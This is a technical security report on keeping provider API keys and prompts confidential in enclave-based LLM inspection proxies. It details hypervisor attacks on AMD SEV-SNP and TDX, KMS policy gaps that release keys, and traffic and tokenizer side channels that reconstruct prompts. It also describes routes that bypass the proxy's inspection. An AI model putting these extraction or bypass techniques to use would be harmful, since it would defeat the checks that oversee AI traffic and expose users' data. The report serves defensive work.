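Each log entry contains the time, the caller, the master key, the enclave's ID and its image measurement, as AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail* shows. The operator can search these entries for measurements they don't recognise. Prowler, an open-source scanner for cloud accounts, now looks for the zeroed measurements of debug-mode enclaves in the last 90 days of entries, according to Ruiz and Vílchez López in *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?* Prowler can't find a debug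 enclave that never called KMS. The log records only the release of the data key, not what anybody did with the provider key afterwards.

### When the host has a say in the release

An attacker with root on the proxy's server also gets the server's role, which is the set of AWS permissions that programs on the server can use. This doesn't automatically give them control of the AWS account, but if the role can change the key policy, they can add their own enclave's measurement to the policy or remove the attestation requirement.

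An attacker often doesn't need to change the key policy to get the data key without an enclave. A new master key's default policy gives the whole account full access, which the account can then grant to individual roles. Ruiz and Vílchez López report that many organisations add a statement requiring attestation but forget to remove an older one that allows decryption without it. KMS accepts a request if any statement allows it and none forbids it, so a role covered by the older statement can still get the data key. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) includes an example policy whose first entry lets in any role with KMS permissions, even though the policy appears to restrict the key to one measurement. Naming a specific administrator in that entry, or explicitly denying everyone else, fixes this.

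Administrators are also a risk. They can't decrypt with the master key by default, but AWS's *Default key policy* warns that they can change the key's policy to give themselves permission. Keeping the master key in a separate AWS account is safer. According to AWS's *Change a key policy*, the usual tools can't change the policy of a key in another account, so an attacker who took over the proxy's account would still need an approved enclave to get the data key.

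The host can also interfere with messages between the enclave and KMS. KMS encrypts its reply with the enclave's public key, but anyone who has seen that key can do the same. A host that controls the traffic can therefore send the enclave a data key it chose, along with a different provider key encrypted with that data key.

Some model providers let account owners look up past requests, so an attacker can read prompts by giving the enclave an API key to the attacker's own account. The enclave sends each prompt to the correct address, and the prompt then appears in that account's history. AEGIS's host could do this without attacking KMS, because it supplies the provider key for every request. The address table fixes which provider receives the prompt but not whose account it goes to. The AEGIS proofs don't rule this out, since the provider in their model only receives a request and returns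 a response.

Trail of Bits recommends that the enclave open its own TLS connection to KMS and accept only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority, whose certificate should be part of the measured image. This stops the host from capturing an attestation and reusing it in other requests during the five minutes it is valid. The image should also contain the master key's full identifier, and the enclave should check every reply against it. Otherwise the host can direct the enclave to an unprotected master key. Trail of Bits advises against using Amazon's C library for these calls because it found flaws in the library that let the host attack the enclave.

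If the host or its operator runs the key service, the service needs its own enclave, because otherwise that party can read the keys. In Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the key service runs in a confidential virtual machine and treats the software that manages the surrounding machines as hostile. The company's attestations cover a whole virtual machine as measured at startup, so two containers on the same machine have identical attestations. If the key service checked nothing else, either container could collect the other's secrets. A proxy that shares a confidential virtual machine with other programs therefore needs its own attested identity.

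A correct policy protects the operator from the host, but it doesn't protect clients from the operator. Trail of Bits consider forbidding everyone from changing the policy and having the enclave check its hash before using the key. However, AWS Support can restore a default policy at the owner's request, and Trail of Bits know of no public log that would reveal the change. This loophole hardly matters for a provider key, because the operator owns the account and can create another key. It would matter if the proxy stored its TLS signing key the same way, because an operator who recovered that key could impersonate the enclave to clients.

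### Why custody decides whether inspection can be enforced

A company that installs an inspection proxy usually wants to claim that the proxy has inspected every request on its account. Whether this is true depends on who holds the provider's API key.

A provider accepts any request with a valid key and normally cannot tell whether it has been inspected. If the host holds the key, an intruder or an employee with host access who wants to avoid the filter can use the company's account to send uninspected requests directly to the provider. They cannot make a client's prompt skip inspection this way, because the client encrypts it to the enclave.

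If the key exists only in the enclave and the enclave sends it only to the provider, every request that uses the key must pass through the inspector. A fixed address table like the one in AEGIS would help keep the key from going elsewhere. It would have prevented the LiteLLM flaw from sending provider keys to servers chosen by users.

The company also has to close other routes to the same account. Anyone with an old key from a forgotten configuration file, or a new one created on the provider's website, can bypass the inspector. The company therefore has to protect the permission to create provider keys as carefully as it protects the KMS policy. Controlling keys doesn't stop a developer from using a personal account, so the company has to block those accounts on its network or on the developer's machine.

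An intruder on the host could still misuse an API key kept in the enclave. In AEGIS, the host controls which callers can use the proxy, so the intruder could approve their own requests and run up charges. But those requests would pass through the inspector, and the intruder would lose access once the operator removed them from the host, unlike someone who had stolen the key itself.

Xie and colleagues mention a suitable change to AEGIS, but only as a future extension that would let one proxy serve customers who distrust each other. The host would store the provider keys encrypted under a key that only the enclave holds. The host could still choose an account by name, and the enclave would decrypt the matching provider key. The enclave would need a way to recover its own key after every restart.

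### Stored keys and rollback

A proxy can store its API keys using Intel SGX's sealed storage. The processor derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity, so the host can store the sealed data but can't decrypt it. Sealing needs no outside service, but another machine can't read the data. The next release of the proxy can't read it either if the encryption key depends on the enclave's exact measurement.

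Nitro Enclaves have no storage of their own, so operators use KMS. A confidential virtual machine can keep secrets on an encrypted disk, but the host controls that disk. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws in several confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a standard Linux format for disk encryption. The flaws could let an attacker with access to the disk extract confidential data and change what was stored.

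Even when the encryption is sound, the host can choose which ciphertext to return. Suppose it stores encrypted provider keys for a production account and for a test account whose history many employees can read. When the enclave requests the production key, the host returns the encrypted test key, which decrypts normally because both keys were encrypted with the same master key. The enclave then sends production prompts to the test account.

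KMS can prevent this with an encryption context, a label such as "production" that must be the same at encryption and decryption. The enclave has to choose the label, because a host that supplies the label can swap it along with the ciphertext. The operator should also remove permission to encrypt under the master key once setup is finished. Otherwise an attacker with that permission can encrypt their own provider key with the correct label.

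A label doesn't prevent rollback, because last month's production key has the same label as today's. Rolling back a provider key is mostly harmless as long as the operator has revoked the old key, because the enclave's requests then fail, which the host could have caused anyway.

Rollback does more damage to records that no outside party checks. If the proxy stored a list of revoked gateway credentials, the host could restore an earlier copy and readmit a client the operator had removed. If it stored each client's monthly spending, the host could reset the total. AEGIS's billing records are on the host and exposed to this attack. A proxy that enforces its own limits needs a counter that the host can't roll back, like the one Meta uses in AMD's processor, or an outside service that records the latest version.

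### Replacing keys after a suspected breach

If an intruder has had root on the host for a week, the operator should replace the provider key even if the release policy looks correct. The policy may have had a gap, or the enclave's code may have had a flaw that the host could exploit.

The operator has to update the release policy before issuing a new key, because the host can start an old enclave image as easily as a current one. If the policy still lists the measurement of a flawed release, KMS will give that release the new key. Prowler can compare the measurements in a policy with a list that the operator maintains. A policy that checks only PCR8, the signing certificate, can't exclude one old release while accepting others signed with the same certificate, so the operator has to sign the fixed release with a new certificate and stop accepting the old one. Policy changes also take some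 time to spread through AWS.

The operator then creates a new provider key on a clean machine, encrypts it, restarts the enclaves to load it, and revokes the old key. If theft is likely, revoking the old key first is better, even though this causes an outage, because a thief may use the key within hours, as happened in the October LiteLLM compromise.

Rotating the master key in KMS is not a substitute, because data keys encrypted before the rotation can still be decrypted afterwards, as Trail of Bits explains. Replacing those data keys is also awkward, because the KMS operation that re-encrypts them doesn't support attestation. A proxy is easier to clean up than an encrypted database, though, because once the provider has revoked an API key, it no longer matters who can decrypt the old copy.

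Keeping the key only in the enclave also makes theft easier to notice. The provider's usage record should match the enclave's count, and any extra usage in the provider's record suggests that someone else has the key. The enclave would have to sign its counts, since a compromised host could alter an unsigned billing record to hide the difference.

### Short-lived and narrow keys

A key that expires after an hour is less useful to a thief than one that works until somebody revokes it. But if the host fetches a new key every hour, an intruder can take each one as it arrives. Expiry limits the damage after the operator has removed the intruder, while releasing the key only to an attested enclave also protects it during the break-in.

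Using temporary credentials can conflict with keeping credentials away from the host. AWS recommends roles, which provide temporary credentials, over long-term credentials. But if a proxy reaches its models through Amazon and the enclave uses the server's role, those credentials come from the host, which can also use them to call the models directly. The operator could instead use a separate long-term credential that is released only after attestation, but if it leaked, it would stay usable for longer. A key service that issued temporary credentials only to attested enclaves would avoid this trade-off, but the operator would have another service to build and protect.

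Restricting the keys helps in either case. Each proxy should have its own provider key, so that the operator can revoke one key without stopping the other proxies. Where the provider allows it, each key should have a spending limit, work only with the models its proxy needs, and be unable to create other keys or read past requests.

Some services can also restrict a key to certain network addresses. This makes a stolen key useless elsewhere, but on Nitro it can't force traffic through the inspector. The enclave's traffic goes out through the host, so requests from the enclave and the host can arrive from the same address.

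## How a hostile hypervisor can break an enclave from software

A hypervisor that can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory still runs the machine. It can pause the guest (the virtual machine and its software), choose which physical memory holds the guest's pages (4 KB blocks), and move those pages. It delivers interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with something else. It also provides the guest's disk and network card and can change many of the physical processor's settings. Researchers have used each of these powers to read or change protected data, mostly on AMD SEV-SNP.

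### Dropped writes

When a program changes a value, the processor first records the change in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and copies it to main memory later. Some AMD processors let the hypervisor empty the cache without copying the changes. The guest then reads the old value from main memory and continues as if it had never written the new one.

CacheWarp, an attack published in 2024, lets a hostile hypervisor drop a guest's write of its choice without reading or decrypting anything. The hypervisor pauses the guest and saves everything written so far. It then lets the guest run past the chosen write, pauses it again, and discards everything written since the save.

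In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues used dropped writes to log in to an SSH server without a password and then become root. They developed these two attacks on SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, because pausing the guest at an exact point is easier there. A third attack, which they also demonstrated on SEV-SNP, recovered an RSA private key within six seconds.

An RSA key has two secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and a public product $N = pq$. To sign a padded message $m$, many programs calculate the signature modulo $p$ and modulo $q$ separately and then combine the results. If a dropped write corrupts only the half modulo $p$, the faulty signature $s'$ is still correct modulo $q$. With the public exponent $e$, the number $s'^e - m$ is then a multiple of $q$ but not of $p$, so

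$$\gcd(s'^e - m,\ N) = q$$

and the attacker can work out the private key. A proxy that accepts TLS 1.2 with an RSA certificate could lose its TLS signing key this way, which is what a relay attacker needs. TLS 1.3 is safer against this calculation because it adds random padding that the attacker doesn't know.

Writes from devices to the guest's memory are also exposed. AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that let a host selectively drop these writes, and rated its severity at only 1.8 out of 10.

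### Corrupted registers and stack pointers

Linux reserves one interrupt number for old programs to request operating system services. In *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara et al., 2024), a hostile hypervisor sent this interrupt to a guest that had requested nothing. The guest handled it as a request and wrote the result to the register that also holds function return values. If the guest had just checked a password, this could turn a refusal into an approval. The attack worked on both SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

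*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) attacks the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its local variables and return addresses. The hypervisor changes a processor setting to shift the guest's record of where the stack ends, so the program reads the wrong values. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack recovered a 2048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature, bypassed SSH and administrator passwords, and ran code in the guest's kernel. The attack needs simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two programs run on one processor core at once. Turning SMT off prevents the attack but reduces capacity somewhat.

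### Guessing memory by moving it

SEV-SNP encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. A block $P$ at physical address $a$ becomes

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $K$ is the guest's key and $T_a$ is a value that depends only on the address. The same text at the same address therefore always gives the same ciphertext. SGX and TDX stop the host's software from reading or writing this ciphertext, but SEV-SNP stops it only from writing, as Wilke explains in a doctoral thesis.

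Heracles relies on the hypervisor being able to read ciphertext and have guest pages moved, which clouds do to reorganize memory. The hypervisor records the ciphertext of a secret and moves the secret's page elsewhere. It then sends the guest a network packet containing a guess and moves the page that holds the packet to the secret's old address. If the ciphertext there matches the recorded one, the guess is right.

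An attacker guessing a whole 16-byte block at once would have to try up to $2^{128}$ values. But programs often copy or receive text one byte at a time, and an attacker who already knows the rest of the block needs at most 256 guesses for each new byte, or $16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$ guesses for all sixteen.

*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) took up to 2.5 seconds to recover each byte, and about 0.7 seconds on average for ordinary text. It recovered typed passwords, cryptographic keys, and a login token from the Authorization header of a request to a small web server. Many LLM services use the same header for API keys. At 0.7 seconds per character, a 100-character key would take 70 seconds. To get the token, the attacker had to make the victim's browser send many requests of different lengths, so that each character in turn fell at the edge of a block. An attack on a proxy would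 need similar control over its requests, or a moment when the proxy copies the key byte by byte. *Heracles* did force Linux's own copying routine to work one byte at a time.

Relocate-Vote, another attack from 2025, also relies on moving pages and reading their ciphertext. AMD has since added a firmware option that restricts page moves, and its Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor. Ciphertext hiding is off by default, and Heracles reports an unsuccessful attempt to get it working on a Zen 5 machine.

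### Misleading the security processor

A small separate processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), manages AMD's SEV-SNP. The PSP sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory. For each guest, it keeps an encrypted page of metadata with the guest's measurement and policy. The policy specifies whether the host may debug the guest, which means reading and writing all of the guest's memory.

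Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found a setting that makes the PSP ignore the main cores' caches. The hypervisor could change it at any time, after which the PSP and the main cores could see different values at the same address. The main attack used this to replace a guest's metadata:

1. The hypervisor starts a guest with debugging allowed and copies its encrypted metadata page. No client would trust this guest, because its attestation says that debugging is on.
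2. It shuts that guest down and starts the real one, with debugging off. The client's checks pass, and the client sends its secrets.
3. It writes the old metadata to a page it still owns, so that the new contents exist only in the cores' caches. It then gives the page to the PSP as a fresh metadata page.
4. The PSP, which no longer checks the caches, prepares the page in main memory.
5. The hypervisor flushes the caches, and the old metadata overwrites what the PSP wrote. The PSP now accepts debugging commands for the real guest.

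Schlüter and Shinde also dropped the write that delivers random numbers to a program, which left the program with whatever was already in memory. They also replaced a function in the guest's kernel with data they had sent in a ping.

AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives the flaw a medium severity score of 4.0. It describes a risk to integrity but not confidentiality, and says that exploitation depends on precise timing. The published experiments contradict this, since the debugging attack succeeded every time and could read any of the guest's memory.

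Staleus is one of several attacks on the PSP. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the page-ownership table while the PSP was setting it up. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misrouted the PSP's memory traffic to gain read and write access and forge attestations. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the PSP write attacker-controlled values.

The newest attack, Mior, redirects the PSP's traffic to a graphics card during start-up. The PSP seems to check its work by reading the values back, and the card returns the expected values while part of the real ownership table stays empty. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers then turned on debugging in a protected guest and read and wrote its memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless guest's measurement into a malicious one, so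 the malicious guest's attestations described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding on.

XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls the attack software-only. However, the attacker must control the server's BIOS and a suitable device as well as the hypervisor. A cloud company controls all three, but an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor may not. Skyfall, an attack that became public in the same week, requires control of only the hypervisor. It reads register contents left behind when a guest fails to start, and in a test it recovered a disk-encryption key.

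More attacks of this kind seem likely. On a Zen 5 chip, Schlüter and Shinde found more than 8 million readable registers in the network of settings that Staleus exploits. They estimate that testing one of the network's 4,096 blocks would take 2.5 years if every access crashed the machine. They also found four other registers that redirect the PSP's memory traffic, although they have not turned these into an attack.

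### What these attacks could do to a proxy

Suppose an inspection proxy sets a variable to "allow", runs its scanner, and changes the variable to "refuse" if the scanner finds a password. If the hypervisor drops the second write, the proxy sends the prompt. The proxy should start from "refuse", so that a dropped write blocks the request. But the variable may still hold "allow" from the previous request if the hypervisor drops the write that resets it. To prevent this, the proxy can store each verdict with a hash of the request it applies to, and compare the hash before sending. This doesn't stop an attack that can make the program skip the comparison, as CacheWarp and StackWarp potentially can.

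A dropped write does limited damage to a destination check like the one in AEGIS. If the variable keeps the previous request's address, the prompt goes to the wrong provider, but one that is still in the table. An attacker with full write access can do much worse by replacing an address in the table with that of their own server. The attestation still verifies, because the platform measured the table when it loaded the image. (AEGIS itself runs on Nitro, so this would apply to a version moved to SEV-SNP.)

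An attacker who can read all of the proxy's memory gets every key in it, including the provider key and the TLS signing key. Predictable random numbers can be just as damaging, because they can let the attacker work out the secret $y$ used for a connection.

Forged attestations also defeat attestation-gated key release. An attacker can start a malicious guest whose forged attestation shows the proxy's measurement, then request the provider key from the key service without breaking into the real proxy. The AEGIS proofs don't cover these attacks because they assume sound hardware.

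### Patches and what a client must require

| Attack | Where it works | What the attacker needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | AMD Zen 3 | Hypervisor | Microcode update; Zen 4 includes the fix |
| Heckler | SEV-SNP and Intel TDX | Hypervisor | Mitigated |
| Heracles | Shown on Zen 3; page moves also work on Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Option to restrict page moves (May 2025); ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 |
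| StackWarp | AMD, with SMT on | Hypervisor | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| RMPocalypse | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | AMD has released mitigations |
| Fabricked | AMD lists fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Administrator access to the host, according to AMD | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Platform firmware, November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

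*StackWarp* reports the status of CacheWarp and Heckler, and the server maker MiTAC Computing reports that of RMPocalypse in its *Security Center*, a list of security updates.

The host's owner installs these fixes, so a client has to find out from the attestation whether they are present. AMD's attestations contain version numbers for several pieces of firmware, including one called TCB[SNP] for the firmware that runs SEV-SNP. (Intel's attestations have similar numbers, which a client can compare with a list that Intel publishes.) For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives these minimums:

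| Processor series | Minimum TCB[SNP] |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, plus a flag that AMD calls a mitigation bit |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 |

Each generation has its own numbering, so the client must identify the processor before comparing versions. A client that applied the newest generation's minimum of 5 to every machine would accept 9004 servers with badly outdated firmware. The minimums also rise over time. AMD had set the 7003 series minimum at 24 after an earlier flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode. A client that never updates its minimum will keep accepting machines with known flaws, but one that raises it before the cloud company has installed the fix will lose access to the proxy.

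AMD's advisory on Staleus gives no TCB[SNP] value. AMD fixed Staleus and Fabricked in the same platform firmware releases, so a 9004 or 9005 machine that meets the minimum TCB[SNP] for Fabricked probably has both fixes. The client can't be certain, because TCB[SNP] covers only one part of a platform firmware release.

Besides rejecting debug mode, the client should reject a guest whose attested policy allows unrestricted page moves. AMD's attestations also have fields for whether SMT and ciphertext hiding are on. These settings are worth requiring, but Schlüter and Shinde note that a host could use another attack, Staleus, to forge a metadata page that allows page moves again.

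Requiring a minimum patch level protects clients only against flaws that the vendor has fixed and the client knows about. Schlüter and Shinde reported Staleus in September 2025, AMD gave server makers the fixes in November and December, and it published its advisory in June 2026. No fix existed for more than two months, and clients had no public reason to require one for another six months. An operator whose proxy ran on an affected machine during that time can't tell from a later attestation whether somebody had already copied the proxy's keys.

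### Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Several of these attacks fail on Intel. CacheWarp doesn't work because Intel disables the cache-emptying instruction when SGX is active, and TDX needs SGX to sign its attestations. TDX returns zeros when a hypervisor tries to read a guest's memory, which stops Heracles unless the attacker can tap the memory hardware. According to XCA's *Staleus* (2026), that attack doesn't apply to TDX or Arm's equivalent because neither relies on a co-processor like the PSP.

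This shows that TDX resists these particular attacks, but it doesn't show that TDX is safer overall, and Heckler did work on it. The number of published attacks also depends on where researchers look, so a shorter list for TDX would be weak evidence that it has fewer flaws. Overlapping teams at ETH Zurich produced most of the recent attacks on AMD, and they found the Staleus setting partly by reading AMD's published start-up code and Linux's files for AMD graphics cards.

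On Nitro, an attacker with root on the parent server doesn't control Amazon's hypervisor, so they can't pause the enclave at a chosen instruction, move its pages or change the processor's settings. An attacker who did control the hypervisor wouldn't need these techniques. Outside researchers can't buy a Nitro server to test, as they can an AMD one, so a lack of published breaks would be weak evidence that the hypervisor is hard to attack.

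### Hostile input from the host

A host can also attack an enclave through ordinary software bugs. Most operating systems and drivers weren't written to guard against the machine they run on, so a network driver may not check the length of the data it receives from the network card. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *CounterSEVeillance*, point out that much of the code in a whole virtual machine has never been vetted against a hostile host. For example, Schlüter and Shinde cite the BadAML attack, which injected malicious code through guest firmware that the attestation didn't cover.

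A smaller enclave gives the host fewer places to supply input. On Nitro, all input arrives over one local channel, but the code that reads it can still have flaws, like those Trail of Bits found in Amazon's C library.

Even a relay as small as AEGIS has to treat the host's messages as hostile. When the host replies to a routing question, its reply contains a provider key, which the enclave copies into a header of the outgoing request. If the enclave accepted a line break inside the key, the host could add its own headers, or possibly a whole second request. The relay should check the length and characters of every field before using it. To test these checks, the builder can replace the host's side of the channel with a program that sends oversized, malformed and out-of-order replies, and confirm that the enclave rejects them all.

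## What the host learns from sizes, timing and memory access

A host can learn a good deal about a prompt without breaking into the enclave or altering its memory. The host carries all of the enclave's encrypted traffic. On Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, the hypervisor also manages the enclave's memory and shares the processor's caches with the enclave.

### AEGIS's leakage profile

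Xie and colleagues list everything AEGIS's host still sees when every protection works. They call this list the leakage profile, $\mathcal{L}$.

| What the host sees | What it can suggest |
|---|---|
| Gateway credential and time of each request | Who is working, and when |
| Provider, account, server name and network address | Which service handles the request |
| Length of the request and of its encrypted records | How much text or code the agent sent |
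| Length of the reply, its record sizes and the gaps between them | The topic, and sometimes the words |
| Whether the reply finished, failed or needed a retry | Whether the user or the provider cut it short |
| Token counts for billing | The exact size of the prompt and the reply |

Request lengths reveal more with a coding agent than with a chatbot. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so it is longer than the previous one by roughly the combined size of the last reply and the last command's output. If the agent has just opened a file from a public repository, the host may be able to identify the file from its size alone.

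The confidentiality proof for AEGIS doesn't cover anything in this profile. How much $\mathcal{L}$ reveals depends on how well an attacker can interpret it.

### From record sizes to words

A model produces its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many services send each token as soon as it is ready, in its own encrypted record. Encryption hides the text but preserves its length:

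$$\text{size of ciphertext} = \text{size of plaintext} + C$$

Suppose a model replies "You should revoke the key." Each token travels in a 100-byte wrapper, and TLS adds 22 bytes, so every record is 122 bytes plus the length of its token. (Tokens usually include the space before the word.)

| Token | You | should | revoke | the | key | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, with space | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
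| Record size in bytes | 125 | 129 | 129 | 126 | 126 | 123 |

The host can work out the 122 bytes by sending a few prompts of its own. It then subtracts 122 from each record's size to get the sequence 3, 7, 7, 4, 4, 1.

Many sentences fit any given sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, give the example of "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes about 796,000 possible sentences. Weiss and colleagues narrowed the choice by training one language model to predict a reply's opening sentence from its token lengths, and another to predict each later sentence from its token lengths and the sentence before. They trained both models on sample replies from the target assistant, which tends to reuse stock phrases.

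In tests on OpenAI's and Microsoft's assistants, the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and identified the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53% for the same attack. The attack assumed English text, no padding, and records that exposed the length of every token. It recovers replies, not prompts, but replies often repeat the question.

These results are for ordinary prose. The fixed parts of a tool call should be easy to recognise from their lengths, but a random API key would not be, because no guess at a random string is more likely than another.

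Weiss and colleagues considered a network eavesdropper, who must get onto the right path and collect sample replies. Xie and colleagues point out that a proxy's operator already carries every connection and can collect samples through its own provider accounts.

### Recognising topics and tasks

Some providers now pad their messages or send several tokens at once, which makes it harder to recover words. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed that an eavesdropper can often still recognise a topic. They asked 28 models, in 100 wordings, whether money laundering is legal, and mixed these questions with 11,716 unrelated ones from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes of the records and the time between them.

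Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 100% if it ranks every conversation on the target topic above all the others. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (The paper's text gives 98%, but its table supports only 97%.) Sending several tokens per message gave only partial protection. Classifiers still scored 91% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six tokens at a time, and 84% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55.

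McDonald and Bar Or also estimate what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 models, they project that a classifier could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms. The data can't support this, because even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been test cases and none had caused a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the classifier would raise about 13 false alarms for each conversation it correctly found. A proxy's host has an easier task, because it knows which client sent each request and can combine evidence from many conversations.

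In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later tested whether traffic reveals what kind of work people and agents are doing. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models. Using only the reply traffic, their classifier identified the type of prompt, such as code generation or summarisation, 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance among the six types. It also identified the model 97.7% of the time, but AEGIS's host doesn't need this because the enclave gives it a label for the model.

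They also recorded teams of agents doing ten kinds of task, including bug fixing and contract analysis. The classifier identified the task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 66.5–78% of the time from a single agent's. When they removed all size information, it still identified 54–59% of tasks from the rhythm of the calls, compared with 10% by chance. Padding alone therefore wouldn't hide what an agent is doing.

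These tests favoured the attacker, who had samples of every possible task and recorded the traffic before it crossed a network. A distant eavesdropper would probably do worse. A proxy's host sees traffic at much the same point as the researchers did, so their figures are a better guide to what the host could learn.

### Padding, and why the host can't switch it off

If the enclave pads each message in the example to 128 bytes before encrypting it, every record is 150 bytes, and the host can't tell tokens of up to 28 characters apart by size. The reply grows from 758 to 900 bytes, or 19%.

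The host can still count six records. To hide the count, the enclave could always send a multiple of 64 records, but this short reply would then take 9,600 bytes, nearly 13 times its original size. The enclave would also have to stop reporting exact token counts for each request, though it could report a daily total for each client instead.

Xie and colleagues suggest padding as a future addition to AEGIS. TLS 1.3 lets a sender add padding that the receiver removes, so the relay would still deliver every byte unchanged. The padding would hide sizes only in traffic that the enclave sends, although Xie and colleagues expect it to hide them completely. The host carries each reply twice, first from the provider to the enclave and then from the enclave to the client, so it can read the token lengths from the provider's records before the enclave pads anything.

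Only the provider can pad the records it sends. McDonald and Bar Or report that Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each streamed message. AEGIS passes this field on to the client, so the field protects the reply on both connections. A gateway that converts replies to another format may drop the field, and would then need to add its own padding.

If the provider doesn't pad streamed replies, the client can turn streaming off. The host then sees only the reply's total length and how long it took. The agent has to wait for the whole reply, but this adds less delay with an inspection proxy, which already has to hold back each tool call until its scanner approves it.

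An enclave can protect padding better than an ordinary proxy, where the operator can switch it off and the client can't tell who did it or why. In an enclave, the padding code and its settings can be part of the measured image. If the host removed the code or reduced the block size, the measurement would change and the sidecar would refuse to send the prompt. The host can't strip the padding in transit either, because it is inside the encryption. The host can only delay or drop records. Settings that the enclave loads from the host after it starts aren't protected unless the measured code checks them.

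### Page faults, caches and ciphertext

A program that looks up a word in a table reads an address that depends on the word. Memory encryption hides what is at that address, but the hypervisor may still find out which address the program read. Software on the host has three main ways to do this:

- Page faults. The hypervisor makes a page of memory temporarily unavailable. When the guest next uses that page, the processor stops the guest and reports the page to the hypervisor.
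- Caches. The processor keeps recently used memory in 64-byte pieces called cache lines. Small differences in timing can reveal which lines the guest has used.
- Ciphertext. On AMD SEV-SNP, unless ciphertext hiding is on, the hypervisor can see when the value at an address changes and when it returns to an earlier one.

On Intel TDX, the hypervisor can't edit the guest's protected page tables directly or read the guest's ciphertext from software, but it still shares the processor's caches with the guest. Intel also tries to prevent single-stepping, in which the hypervisor pauses the guest after every instruction. *TDXploit* revived single-stepping with over 99.99% accuracy after Intel had improved this defence, but each step takes about 3.7 ms, so a long attack is slow and easy to notice.

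### TDXRay

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, in *TDXRay*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, tested what a hypervisor can still observe on TDX without single-stepping. They found four usable signals:

| Signal | What the hypervisor observes | Precision | Works from another core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPTrace | The guest stops when it uses a page that the hypervisor has blocked | 4 KB or 2 MB | Yes |
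| Load+Probe | Reading a guest address returns only zeros, but takes longer if the guest has used it recently | 64 bytes | Yes |
| TSX-Probe | A special group of memory operations fails if the guest has the address in its cache | 64 bytes | No |
| MWAIT-Probe | A sleeping core wakes when the guest uses a chosen address | 64 bytes | Yes |

SEPTrace uses functions that Intel provides to let clouds move virtual machines and reorganise their memory. TDX has no setting to turn these functions off, even for a guest that never needs them. Load+Probe can also distinguish reads from writes, because a write causes a longer delay.

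The paper's tool, also called TDXRay, combines page faults with a cache signal. The page fault shows which page the guest used, and the cache signal shows which part of that page. The tool runs on the host and requires no changes to the guest's software.

They first tested the signals on an old version of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables. They tried to recover part of the key's first byte, a standard benchmark. TSX-Probe succeeded in all 1,000 attempts and took 89 ms on average. Load+Probe with an ordinary timer succeeded in 99.4% of attempts, and MWAIT-Probe in 97.7%. OpenSSL, the library they tested, disables this version by default, so the result shows how clear the signals are, not that current TLS connections are in danger.

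The second target was llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up pieces of it in a vocabulary. Llama 3.2's vocabulary has 128,256 entries spread over 2,175 pages of memory. The hypervisor can reconstruct the prompt by watching which entries the tokenizer reads. Running the model on a protected graphics processor doesn't help, because tokenizing usually happens on the main processor.

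The attacker first has to find where each part of the vocabulary is in memory, by sending prompts of their own and watching the result. This took about six hours, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. After that, the attacker needs to see a victim's prompt only once. The researchers tested this with 500 questions and 500 invented customer profiles:

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
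| Questions: average similarity to the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions: recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles: US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles: card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Another language model cleaned up the recovered questions. For the profiles, the researchers counted a success only if the raw output contained the exact value. Tokenizing a question under observation took 62 ms on average with Llama 3.2 and 346 ms with Gemma 3, so a user would hardly notice.

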